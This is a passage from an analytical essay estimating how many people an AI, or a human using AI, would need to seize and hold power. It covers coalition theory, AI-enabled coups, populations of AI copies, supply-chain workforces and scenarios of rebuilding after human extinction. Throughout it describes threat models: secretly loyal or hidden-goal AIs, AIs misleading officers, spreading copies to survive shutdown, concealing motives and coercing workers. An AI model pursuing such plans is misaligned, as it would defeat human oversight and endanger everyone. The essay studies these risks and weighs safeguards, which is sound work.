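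Martin admits that Sharp's theory fits dictatorships better than markets or bureaucracies, where the same official takes orders from above and gives them to people below. If an AI's influence ran through thousands of offices, people might not know whom to disobey.

### The winning coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, made the idea more exact by defining two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may contain millions of voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship.

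The size of the coalition affects how a leader buys support. A leader with $1 billion a year to spend and a coalition of 1,000 can give each member $1 million. With a coalition of 10 million, each would get only $100, and the leader would probably do better spending the money on roads and hospitals, which all the members can use. Leaders with large coalitions therefore have more reason to govern well.

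The selectorate matters because it supplies replacements for coalition members. Suppose a rival offers to overthrow the leader, but members of the coalition don't know whom the rival will keep. If the rival chooses at random, each member's chance of a place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. For a coalition of 1,000 drawn from 2,000 people, the chance is one in two. If a million people are eligible, the chance is one in 1,000, so a member who now gets $1 million a year would expect only $1,000 a year on average from switching sides. The leader can therefore keep such people loyal quite cheaply. A real rival would probably reward the people who had helped, which weakens the effect, but the basic point is sound. The rules for rulers in *Selectorate theory*, a short summary of the group's work, include keeping the coalition small and having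 many people available to replace dissenters.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical method used in the theory's main tests biased the results. The theory's creators accepted that criticism and ran new tests, which they say support the theory. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two concepts are in dictatorships, where the formal institutions that should define them may be missing or meaningless. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built another measure and tested it against eight common indicators of regime type. The theory is a reasonable guide to what happens as the coalition shrinks, but we can't use it to work out how many people an AI would need to rule a country such as France.

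The coalition is also smaller than the group of people whose obedience a ruler needs. A dictator can dismiss any one police officer with little effect, but could not govern if all of them stopped working. Automation threatens this collective power more than any other.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could reduce the number of people needed to hold power to one. Like Sharp, they start from the observation that even dictators rely on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. If machines did all three jobs and obeyed one person, nobody's refusal would matter. The new ruler could even replace the coup's supporters, because machines would provide,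 in the terms of selectorate theory, an almost unlimited pool of replacements.

The report describes three ways one person or a few people could get control of such machines. A head of state might openly insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, perhaps during a crisis when nobody wants to delay. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him or her, replace the staff with obedient AIs, and order those AIs to build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation until an army bought the result. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to hack military machines or to design and build new ones. Researchers have trained AI models that conceal a goal until a certain signal appears, but as of 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover.

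A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions, perhaps two or three thousand soldiers. The plotters also had to keep the rest of the army from intervening. Officers are more likely to stand aside if they think the coup has already succeeded, so an AI that advised all of them could tell each one that the others had joined.

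Partial automation is harder to judge. Suppose a dictator relies on 100,000 soldiers and police, and machines take over 99% of their work. The dictator now needs only 1,000 people. Dividing $1 billion among them gives each person $1 million instead of $10,000, so they are much easier to keep loyal. But if those 1,000 are the only people who can repair and arm the machines, a refusal by 100 of them could do more damage than a mutiny by 100 ordinary soldiers would have. A few human jobs could therefore still limit the dictator's power, if the people in them were willing to give up a lot of money.

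Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. No army has such robots today. The argument is convincing about what would follow if armies bought them, since a ruler needs only obedience from soldiers. It is less convincing as a prediction that armies would let one person command all the robots.

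### An AI behind the leader, or in place of one

Forethought also considers a leader who stages a coup with AIs whose real aims the leader has misunderstood. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves. The leader would be a powerful version of the single human interface, a president instead of somebody with a spare bank account. The president's orders would get the AIs everything they needed, and the people who carried out those orders would think they were obeying the president.

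La Boétie's six favourites are a fairly close precedent for an AI adviser. He wrote that they manage their chief so well that people blame him for the favourites' misdeeds as well as his own. An AI adviser could hold the same position, and could also do the work of the 600 people under the six.

The comparison between an AI and a human usurper fails in several ways. The plotters Forethought describes are heads of state, military officials and company leaders, who already have authority when they start. An AI has no office, and hardly anyone would think it had a right to give orders. Hume thought every government needs people to believe in its right to rule, and an AI would lack that support unless it acted through a leader who had it. The leader's interests also differ from the AI's. Someone who wants to be dictator would willingly remove the safeguards that protect parliament, but would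 have good reason to keep the ones that protect a dictator from the AI.

In other respects the AI would have an easier time than a human ruler, who has to make the machines loyal and can never be entirely sure of them. The AI could run the machines with copies of itself, which no human ruler has been able to do. Those copies may already share its aims, though copies with different instructions and information could disagree.

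The AI also couldn't remove the leader whenever it liked. Until machines did the work of soldiers and officials, those people would obey the leader, and many would stop if the leader disappeared. Once machines did that work, the AI could remove the leader without losing much, and the number of people it needed to hold power would fall from one to zero. It might still need people to supply the machines with electricity and spare parts.

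### A population of AIs

Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity without any leader's help and without being cleverer than people. His Cold Takes essay rests on an estimate of how many there would be. It measures computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would take 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. He adapted both numbers from a report by Cotra. If the developer then used the same amount of computing to run copies, it would get:

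10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work, or 317 million copies each working for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Forethought estimates that an AI running around the clock works five times as many hours as a human, so the copies would equal nearly 1.6 billion workers.

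The answer is very sensitive to both inputs. The table gives the number of copies that could run for a year. Its first row uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

| Computing used in training | 10^13 FLOP per second to run a copy | 10^14 | 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
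| 10^28 FLOP | 32 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10^30 FLOP (Karnofsky) | 3.2 billion | 317 million | 32 million |

An estimate of 10^14 FLOP per second looks reasonable for the computing power needed to run a large model of today's kind. A language model needs about two FLOP for each active parameter (the adjustable numbers it uses) to produce one token, or piece of a word, and this estimate assumes a trillion active parameters and 50 tokens a second. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so the true figure for a given model could easily be ten times higher or lower. The middle figure in the first row is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 200,000 copies of GPT-5, but that may be a coincidence.

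The biggest change by 2026 is the likely date. Karnofsky assumed that this kind of AI would arrive around 2036. METR's finding in November that the best models can finish tasks of about a working week makes that look late, at least for work that a computer can check. An earlier arrival would lower his estimate of how many copies the developer could run at first. If human-level AI took only 10^28 FLOP to train, the developer could start with about three million copies instead of 317 million. Three million tireless experts would still be a formidable workforce, but they wouldn't rival humanity in numbers without many more computers.

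Karnofsky expects that to happen quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently. Forethought estimates that AI companies could afford one to ten billion copies by 2030, if AI needed no more computing power than a human brain. Both estimates are plausible, but they only cover how much thinking AIs could do, and even three hundred million programmers working over the internet couldn't do physical jobs such as patrolling a street.

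### From a large population to control

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could set up a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit human allies to buy land and rent computers, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. They would then build robots and weapons there until people hesitated to attack. Since a person would officially own the land, the authorities might find it hard to detect the danger or respond.

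At first, the headquarters would need hardly anyone to defend it. The police would protect it from burglars, as they would the AI's warehouse, and the courts would protect its owner's title. But the AIs would lose this protection when the government learned what the site was for. By then, they would need either enough machines to defend it or people who would defend it knowing its purpose. Karnofsky expects warning signs, but adds that rebels in civil wars can go from waiting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance.

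A published reply to his essay discusses what those human allies would do and why they would help, and suggests that governments might supply the headquarters themselves. If the United States and China thought advanced AI would decide which of them was stronger, each might build a guarded site for its AI, with a separate power supply and a staff of patriotic, isolated people. The AIs wouldn't have to recruit or deceive anyone to get this protection. The reply also gives reasons to doubt that hundreds of millions of AIs could become useful so fast. A manager who received a million new employees would have to work out what each should do, and new products would still need factories, trials and regulators' approval. These delays seem real, though other AIs could do much of the managing.

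A thought experiment that a blogger put to Twitter users in 2023 also tests the argument, but without giving the AI new technology. A hostile superintelligent AI is loose on the internet and can copy itself, but it can't make itself smarter or invent anything fundamentally new. It has to earn money, hire people, stop rival AIs from appearing, gather power, and put its own followers in control of governments before it automates the economy and kills everyone.

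About 34% of those who voted on the whole plan thought the AI would probably succeed, and 49% thought it wouldn't. Stopping rivals was the most disputed step; 44% expected it to work and 49% didn't. These were followers of one blogger answering a quick poll, so the exact percentages mean little. But the disagreement about rivals makes sense, since rival AIs could help people resist.

An AI in this position would need a winning coalition like any other dictator. Its main advantage would be supervision. La Boétie's tyrant needed the 600 because one man couldn't watch 6,000 officials. An AI could assign a copy of itself to watch each official, without relying on ambitious lieutenants. This would take only 6,000 of the 160,000 copies in the table's first row. The AI would still need the officials, and soldiers to enforce their decisions.

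The blogger thinks the AI would very probably win. One reader objected that if the world were so easy to take over, more people would already be trying. The blogger answers that people lack time and skill, struggle to coordinate and fear retaliation, and that most of these problems would trouble an AI less. This answer is reasonable for planning and coordination but weaker for retaliation, because an AI that relied on human followers would have to protect them.

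### When people refuse

People have brought down new rulers by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, soldiers seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Millions of workers joined it, and many officials wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors removed him and the army still killed at least hundreds of people.

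The difference fits Sharp's theory because Kapp could not replace a whole country's workers, while China's leaders could replace one general. Two cases are too few to show how often refusal works, and both involved rulers who needed people.

People could stop an AI by refusing to cooperate only if they knew there was something to refuse. The German strikers knew who had seized Berlin, but a soldier who receives a lawful-looking order from a president under an AI's influence may not know that an AI is involved. If people went on strike only after the takeover became obvious, they might be too late.

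People resisting an AI would also have to act together. Sharp thinks rulers can deal with unorganised people one by one, so resistance usually depends on independent groups such as unions, churches and local governments. An AI that controlled people's messages could make each person think they were alone, or divide them by promising rewards. But people can still meet in a church hall, and a group whose members already trust each other can agree on a strike without the internet.

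Finally, a strike works only if the AI can't replace the strikers. Suppose half of a country's workers strike, and every job matters equally. If nobody else can do the strikers' jobs, output falls by 50%. If machines can do 60% of those jobs, it falls by only 20%. In practice some jobs matter more than others, so a strike could still succeed if the jobs machines couldn't do included running the power stations. But if machines could run those too, the main effect of the strike would be that the strikers lost their wages.

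Cutting the power to an AI would require far fewer people than a general strike. A small crew can switch off a data centre, and OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o despite its users' protests because the company controlled the computers. An AI that had spread to many sites would be harder to stop. If copies ran at 100 sites, and each site had an independent 95% chance of being shut off by evening, the chance of shutting off all of them would be about 0.6%. On average, five would still be running. That might be enough for the AI to start again, though it would struggle to rule a country from five data centres.

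Switching off AI would also hurt people who relied on it. A government might hesitate if hospitals and banks used the same systems, particularly if it was only 70% sure there was a problem. Karnofsky thinks the possibility of a shutdown would make things harder for AIs but shouldn't give us much comfort. How much comfort it gives depends on timing, because it is much easier to switch off one company's suspicious model early than to wait a year and switch off systems that half the economy depends on.

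Governments can act in advance to make refusal more effective. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. It also suggests, more tentatively, that armies never use autonomous weapons against their own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any revolt.

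These rules are meant to raise the number of people needed to hold power. If an illegal order needed five officers' approval, and each had an independent 10% chance of approving it, the chance of all five approving it would be one in 100,000. But if all five asked the same AI whether the order was legal, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the chance could be close to 10%.

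## How many people it takes to keep AI systems running today

Keeping a data centre's computers running for years takes far more people than the small crew that could switch them off. These people include staff at the site and workers throughout the supply chain, such as tin miners on another continent. Any estimate of their number depends on whether it counts everyone in these industries or only the share of their work that supports AI, and on how long the AI has to keep running.

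### The data centre and its electricity

A finished data centre employs few people. In December 2024 Meta announced one in Louisiana with about 500 permanent jobs. It later said the site would use more than two gigawatts of power, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, which means roughly 250 workers per gigawatt. These workers replace broken parts, look after the cooling and the backup generators, and guard the site.

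Parts break often. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Only three of these interruptions required significant work by staff, and software handled the rest. Software can work around a broken chip, but a person still has to replace it. If nobody did, the AI could keep running for quite a while on a shrinking number of chips.

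A power failure would stop it much sooner. A one-gigawatt gas power station can run with a few dozen people on site, and a nuclear one with several hundred. The gas station also depends on people who run wells and pipelines, and both usually depend on crews who repair power lines. The International Energy Agency estimated that about 20 million people worldwide worked in the power sector in 2019, and another 21 million supplied fuels such as coal, oil and gas.

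Very little of this work is for AI. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. Assigning them the same share of the world's power workers gives 300,000 people. This is a fair way to divide the wages, but a grid could not run with 1.5% of its staff, because the crews that repair the lines to data centres also repair them for the towns along the way.

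### What it takes to build one gigawatt

Far more people build this infrastructure than run it. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a report from a Washington think tank, estimates the skilled labour in person-years, where one person-year is one person working for a year. Each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years, each megawatt of power generation takes 6, and each megawatt of transmission takes 0.05. For one gigawatt, which is 1,000 megawatts, this gives:

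- data centre: 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 person-years
- power generation: 1,000 × 6 = 6,000 person-years
- transmission: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 person-years

The total is about 11,000 person-years, so a project that took three years would need nearly 3,700 skilled workers at a time. Electricians alone would spend 1.8 million hours on the data centre, about a year's work for 1,000 electricians. These figures cover tradespeople such as electricians, welders and pipefitters, but not the factory workers who make the turbines and transformers.

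An AI that was only maintaining its existing infrastructure would need this labour again as things wore out. If the buildings, power stations and lines lasted 25 years on average, replacing 4% of them each year would take about 440 person-years of work per gigawatt. Adding the 250 people at the data centre and the staff of a power station brings the total to very roughly 1,000 people per gigawatt. CSIS estimates that generative AI in the United States could need about 50 gigawatts by 2030, which would take about 50,000 people to maintain and run. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, employs more people than that.

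An AI that wanted to grow would need many more people. In the fastest of CSIS's three scenarios, the United States would need more than 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, and in the slowest about 63,000. An apprentice electrician takes four or five years to train, so spending more money can't produce these workers quickly. Replacing them would be just as slow if many died or refused to work.

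### Chips and the people who know how to make them

Chips wear out much faster than buildings. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years. If they last six, an AI would have to replace a sixth of its chips every year to keep the same number running. ChatGPT needed an estimated 30,000 GPUs in 2023, which would mean replacing 5,000 a year. AI companies now run far more than 30,000.

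Very few companies can make the replacements. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) explains that Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips but pays other companies to manufacture them. TSMC makes about 90% of AI chips. It prints their finest patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds those machines.

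TSMC has more than 80,000 employees and ASML about 44,000. ASML buys parts from roughly 5,000 suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for its machines. Deloitte estimated that the chip industry directly employed more than two million people in 2021.

How many of these people work for AI depends on how we count them. Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the chips used to train AI in data centres were less than 1% of all high-end chips. But these chips are very expensive, and AI processors brought in about 15% of TSMC's revenue that year. If we divide TSMC's staff in proportion to revenue, about 12,000 of them worked for AI. But TSMC would probably need most of the people at its advanced factories to make any AI chips at all, because the same staff and machines also make chips for phones.

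It matters which workers keep AI systems running, as well as how many, because much of their skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Cotra and Lee debate what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, since thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra thinks companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, or that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover it by trial and error.

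TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how hard this knowledge is to move. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production by about a year, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and brought in experienced people from Taiwan. The factory now makes advanced chips, but moving the knowledge took a few years even with experts there to teach it. An AI without those experts would presumably take longer, though it could run experiments day and night and would never forget the results.

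### Mines, ships and workers who hardly serve AI at all

Chips and their circuit boards contain tantalum, copper, silver, tin, gold and several other metals. Nvidia reported in 2023 that the tantalum, tin and gold in its products came from 259 companies, according to Muldoon and colleagues. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 21 million people worked in mining worldwide in 2019, and the shipping industry counted about 1.9 million seafarers in 2021. Nearly everything they mine or ship is for uses other than AI. An AI might need only one truckload a year from a copper mine, but people would still have to keep the mine running to supply it.

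Muldoon and colleagues also include the people who label data and those who handle electronic waste. This section doesn't count them towards upkeep, because a finished model can keep running without new labels. The paper also explains that a precise count would be difficult because many companies keep their suppliers secret, and a single company can have hundreds of them.

The table lists these workforces. The last column gives a rough judgment of how soon an AI would lose computing power if everyone in that layer stopped work.

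| Layer | People employed | How much of the work is for AI | When the AI would feel a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | about 500,000 in the United States (2023), including web hosting and other data processing | unknown | days to months |
| Electricity | about 20 million (2019) | under 1.5% | hours to days |
| Fuel supply | about 21 million (2019) | very little | days to months |
| Chip industry | more than 2 million (2021) | about 15% of revenue at TSMC in 2024, probably less elsewhere | months to years |
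| Mining | about 21 million (2019), including coal miners who also appear under fuel | very little | years |
| Shipping | about 1.9 million seafarers (2021) | very little | months to years |

This order matters if people want to put pressure on an AI by refusing to work. Power workers could stop it within days, but they would also cut off hospitals, water pumps and their own homes. Engineers at ASML or TSMC could target AI much more precisely, and far fewer people would have to agree. But the chips already in use would keep working for years, so the engineers' refusal would mostly limit the AI's growth.

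### Tens of millions, or fewer than a million?

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current population of AIs. When she offered this figure in the debate, Lee replied "Yeah." They agree on this even though they disagree by decades about when AI will need nobody at all, but their agreement isn't much evidence, because neither showed how they would reach the number and Cotra said she didn't know what it was. She wanted somebody to map the whole process of producing AI, including how many people, machines and power plants it needs, and then track the number over time.

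The industries in the table employ over 60 million people, even when the coal miners, who appear twice, are counted only once. If we count only AI's share of the work, the total falls below a million. Assigning AI 1.5% of the electricity and fuel workers gives about 600,000, and 15% of the chip industry adds another 300,000. Both percentages are probably too high for 2024, although AI's share has grown since then.

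The minimum number of people needed is probably somewhere between these two totals. The larger total includes oil workers whose product goes into cars and miners who supply jewellers, and an economy that served only AI could close most of those businesses. The smaller total assumes that each industry could shrink to a tiny fraction of its size and still function, which is false for a grid and probably for a chip factory. Cotra's guess seems reasonable for a world with today's mines and factories.

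The total also depends on which supporting workers we count. Essential workers need food, clean water and doctors, and an electrician won't keep coming to work without teachers for the children and bus drivers. If each essential worker needed three others to support them, a million essential workers would mean four million people in total. Over several decades, the AI would also need these people to have children and train them to take over the work.

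Running half as many copies of an AI would halve the number of chips that need replacing, but it wouldn't halve the number of people needed to make them. A chip factory needs at least one specialist in each of its processes however few chips it makes, and most of the supply chain has to exist before the AI can get even one new chip.

Cotra also suggests asking how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. If the deaths were random, quite a small number might disrupt the supply chain for a while, because they would include some people in every essential trade. But the AIs might manage without nearly everyone if somebody chose the survivors carefully. An AI that needed ten million particular people would have no practical need for the other 99.9% or so of humanity, except to support those ten million.

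She also explains why the number of workers matters for takeover. An AI that needs a million workers has to keep a whole society functioning, but one that needs only a few thousand or a few hundred might find enough willing people or coerce others into helping.

### Would an AI that killed everyone destroy itself?

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would then probably stop working, because nobody would be left to run the power plants, repair the grid or replace the chips. Killing everyone would be a very bad way for the AI to pursue any plans it had for the distant future.

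This argument depends on the AI being unable to do the work itself. It might be clever enough to work out how, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without practice, so it would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Even robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't guarantee that it could do the work, since very few people can repair a chip factory.

The AI's risk of failure depends on whether it can try again after a mistake. Suppose its survival requires 100 separate skills, and it has a 99% chance of getting each one right the first time. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it can try each one twice, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, the chance rises to about 99%. An AI with plenty of spare parts could recover from mistakes, unless one cut the power to everything else.

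A superintelligent AI could also practise maintaining itself without people before it killed anybody. AI Impacts accepts this, but thinks people would notice. They would find it very hard to tell whether the AI was lying about its aims, but much easier to tell whether it was making chips or running its own electric grid. People could ask an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself from scratch, for instance by designing a space probe that copies itself, but AI Impacts considers that an obviously dangerous request.

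People might notice the AI learning to run power stations and chip factories and not object, which weakens this reply. Companies already want to automate these facilities to save money, so they might give the AI all the practice it needed and be pleased with the results, and the AI would only have to hide why it wanted to learn.

Another objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and that they live all over the world and disagree about many things. Getting them all to cooperate would be much harder than finding a few helpers. But these workers already do their jobs for wages, so the reply is strongest after a catastrophe, when engineers whose families had just died would have little reason to care about pay.

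Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that people usually expect AI to kill everyone because they think it would want resources and control for some long-term goal. Without such a goal, it would have less reason to preserve itself but also less reason to kill us. This seems right, but some humans commit murder and then suicide, and AI Impacts doesn't rule out that an AI might do the same.

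The harshest criticism under the AI Impacts post is that it shows no effort to think like an AI that wants to solve the problem. Under the copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), one reader argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have secured its independence first. Another expects that the easiest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for several generations.

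Given these objections, the argument gives a competent AI a good reason to delay killing the people it depends on, but no reason to delay taking power over them. The power plants would keep running under a new ruler as long as the staff kept coming to work.

The argument also does not rule out an AI that is dangerous but foolish. A commenter on LessWrong imagines one that plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computers and communications to cause a disaster that kills the people it depends on. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is left to do it, and the AI soon stops running.

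### Rebuilding with a few chips and a robot

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even a competent AI could wipe out humanity and work its way back to running the world after "very little prep work". He expects a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain and needs far less computing power than today's language models. Existing chips might then be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies at human level and speed.

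Supporters of this view begin with a deliberately small case in which everyone is dead and one brilliant AI runs on a single chip, connected to a solar panel, and controls two robots remotely. The robots search empty houses for more chips and panels so the AI can run more copies of itself. They also build more robots from car parts and other scrap. Data centres are full of unused chips, and the AI has plenty of time.

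An advanced AI would eventually need to make new chips, but it wouldn't have to copy TSMC. Today's chip supply chains are complicated largely because companies want to produce huge numbers of chips cheaply. An AI that didn't care about cost could draw each pattern with a beam of electrons, which is much slower than printing it with ultraviolet light but requires far simpler machines. It could make up for their slowness by building millions of them.

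Critics reply that the AI would run out of power long before then. They expect the grid to collapse within days, because it needs constant balancing, fuel and repair, and they expect most generators to break down within weeks or months. Some hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants might run for longer, and an AI could do the control-room work, but it couldn't send anyone out to clear a fallen tree from a power line. This objection is very strong for an AI spread across ordinary data centres.

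This argument is much weaker against an AI that has its own solar panels, which typically last 25 to 30 years and don't need fuel. Many home systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire, so a good enough AI with a robot probably could too. Some critics accept that an AI in this position could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. But it would have little power. A top-end AI chip uses about a kilowatt, roughly the average output of the panels on one large roof, so 10,000 chips would need about 10,000 such roofs.

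The chips would also keep failing. Suppose an AI starts with enough chips to run 160,000 copies of itself (the earlier estimate for the computing power used to train Grok 4) and somehow keeps them all powered. If the chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, it could still run about 30,000 copies after ten years and 5,700 after twenty. Supporters think chips would last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. With an average life of twenty years, it could run about 97,000 copies after ten years and 59,000 after twenty. Either way, it would have decades to learn how to make chips.

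The robots may be the bigger problem. A robot made from scrap is likely to be clumsier than the one that built it, and building it wears out the first. The outcome depends on how many working robots each one can build before it breaks. If the average is 1.5, two robots become more than 6,000 after twenty generations. At an average of 0.9, 1,000 robots dwindle to about 120 over the same period, and the AI eventually runs out of robots. Nobody has tested this. Cheap remotely operated robots can already cook a simple meal, but building another robot is much harder.

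Byrnes's argument also concerns an AI that doesn't exist yet. Today's largest models run on many expensive chips at once, so the few chips in an average street wouldn't be much use to them. Byrnes doesn't think his fears depend on the quick version, and he also describes a slower one in which AI gains power first and the world spends decades building chips and robots before humans die out. That version avoids most of these difficulties because people would do the building.

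### Surviving or staying the same size

Much of this disagreement comes from asking two different questions. Cotra estimates that it takes tens of millions of people to keep today's AIs running and supplied with new chips. Byrnes's supporters are asking whether any AI could survive long enough to rebuild, even if it first lost nearly all of its computing power. Both could be right, just as a company might need 10,000 employees to stay in business, yet one former employee might be able to start again if it closed.

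Which question matters more depends on what the AI wants and how patient it is. Losing its workers would be a disaster for an AI that wanted to keep running millions of copies next year, but one that only wanted control of the distant future might accept a thousandfold loss of computing power and a century of rebuilding. Some sceptics think rebuilding would take at least 300 years, because the easily reached resources are gone and the AI would have so few chips to think with, though this is little more than a guess.

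A slow rebuild would also be risky for the AI if anyone survived. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million alive, and some of them would want revenge or the AI's solar panels. If the AI had only two robots and a few roofs of panels, a dozen people with hammers could take or destroy all of it.

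## How the number of people needed could fall

Cotra's guess of tens of millions of people applies to the AIs and machines that exist now. Each job that companies automate lowers the number of people an AI needs, whether or not any AI tries to bring this about. How far the number falls depends mainly on robots, because most of the remaining work is physical.

### Needing nobody

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the end point of this process as a population of AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain all of it.

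Surviving indefinitely would be much harder for the AIs than surviving for a few years. At first they could shrink their software to fit more copies of themselves on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations, while replacing whatever wore out. Cotra adds in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that they might have to cope with their own pollution and with geomagnetic storms.

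The definition also depends on what companies have built. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots, but if companies had left that job to people and the people died, it might not get robots there before the power failed. Cotra expects the AI industry to put new abilities to use within a couple of years at most, because it faces few regulations and is keen on new technology. If suppliers were slow to automate, she thinks AI companies could try to take over the work themselves. That is easier to imagine for a chip factory than for a national electricity grid.

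### Three thresholds on the way

In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry could cross before then. They depend on what would happen to the industry's output if all the people or all the machines disappeared.

An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce at least some output without people. No major industry has reached this point. Without human labor, for example, farms would harvest nothing today, just as they would have in the year 1000. An industry reaches *parity* when losing its AIs would slow it down more than losing its people. It reaches *supremacy* when people only get in the way, so output would rise if they left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a player who wanted to win the most games per dollar would do better to let the computer play alone.

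The output lost without people and the output lost without machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Farm yields might fall by well over 90% without modern machinery and would fall by 100% without farmers.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from mines to power stations. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, or possibly past it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand over its research at the moment AIs could barely manage it. She expects parity in research about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills much faster than today's, so automating production would mostly require building enough robots and other machines for them to control.

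An industry could be adequate without its AIs being self-sufficient. Suppose that chip factories normally make 40% as many chips each year as are in use, and that losing all the people would cut their output by 95%. They would then make 2% of the original number in use each year. If each chip lasted six years, the AIs would end up with about 12% of the chips they started with, and their population would stop growing.

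### Directing people before replacing them

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that once AI can replace human labour, robot factories could build more and better robot factories ever faster. They divide this process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They expect AI to master thinking before physical work, partly because companies have far more data on how people write documents than on how they use their hands.

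*AI-directed human labour* is physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions in real time. A worker might wear a phone so that the AI can follow the job through its camera and microphone and explain the next step. The AI could also use what it learned from thousands of workers to improve how a whole factory runs, and coordinate people at different sites as a project changed.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect on physical output by multiplying three factors:

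- **Better workers: about 2.** Studies within companies suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI might bring most people up to that level.
- **Better-run companies: about 3.** The top companies are about three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers: about 2.** Many people whose desk jobs had gone to AI would move into physical work.

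The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about ten.

This looks rather high. The first two factors overlap, since top companies do better partly because they have better workers. They may also have better machines, which advice can't supply. Instructions through an earpiece won't give a beginner the manual skill of an experienced welder. The third factor might be possible in a rich country with many office workers, but manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide. With more cautious factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.2, output would be only 3.6 times as high.

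The third factor also doesn't reduce the number of people an AI needs, because it adds workers. If the AI needed only the same output as before, the first two factors would cut 30 million workers to 5 million, or to 10 million with the cautious values. AI-directed labour would still take millions of people, but many of them would need much less training than the people now in those jobs.

### Robots that build robots

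In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making more robots. Factories in a network would make parts for each other's machines and together could reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the robots could multiply by imagining humanoid robots that can do any physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much work, and having an AI direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves might double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. The robot population could then double every five months.

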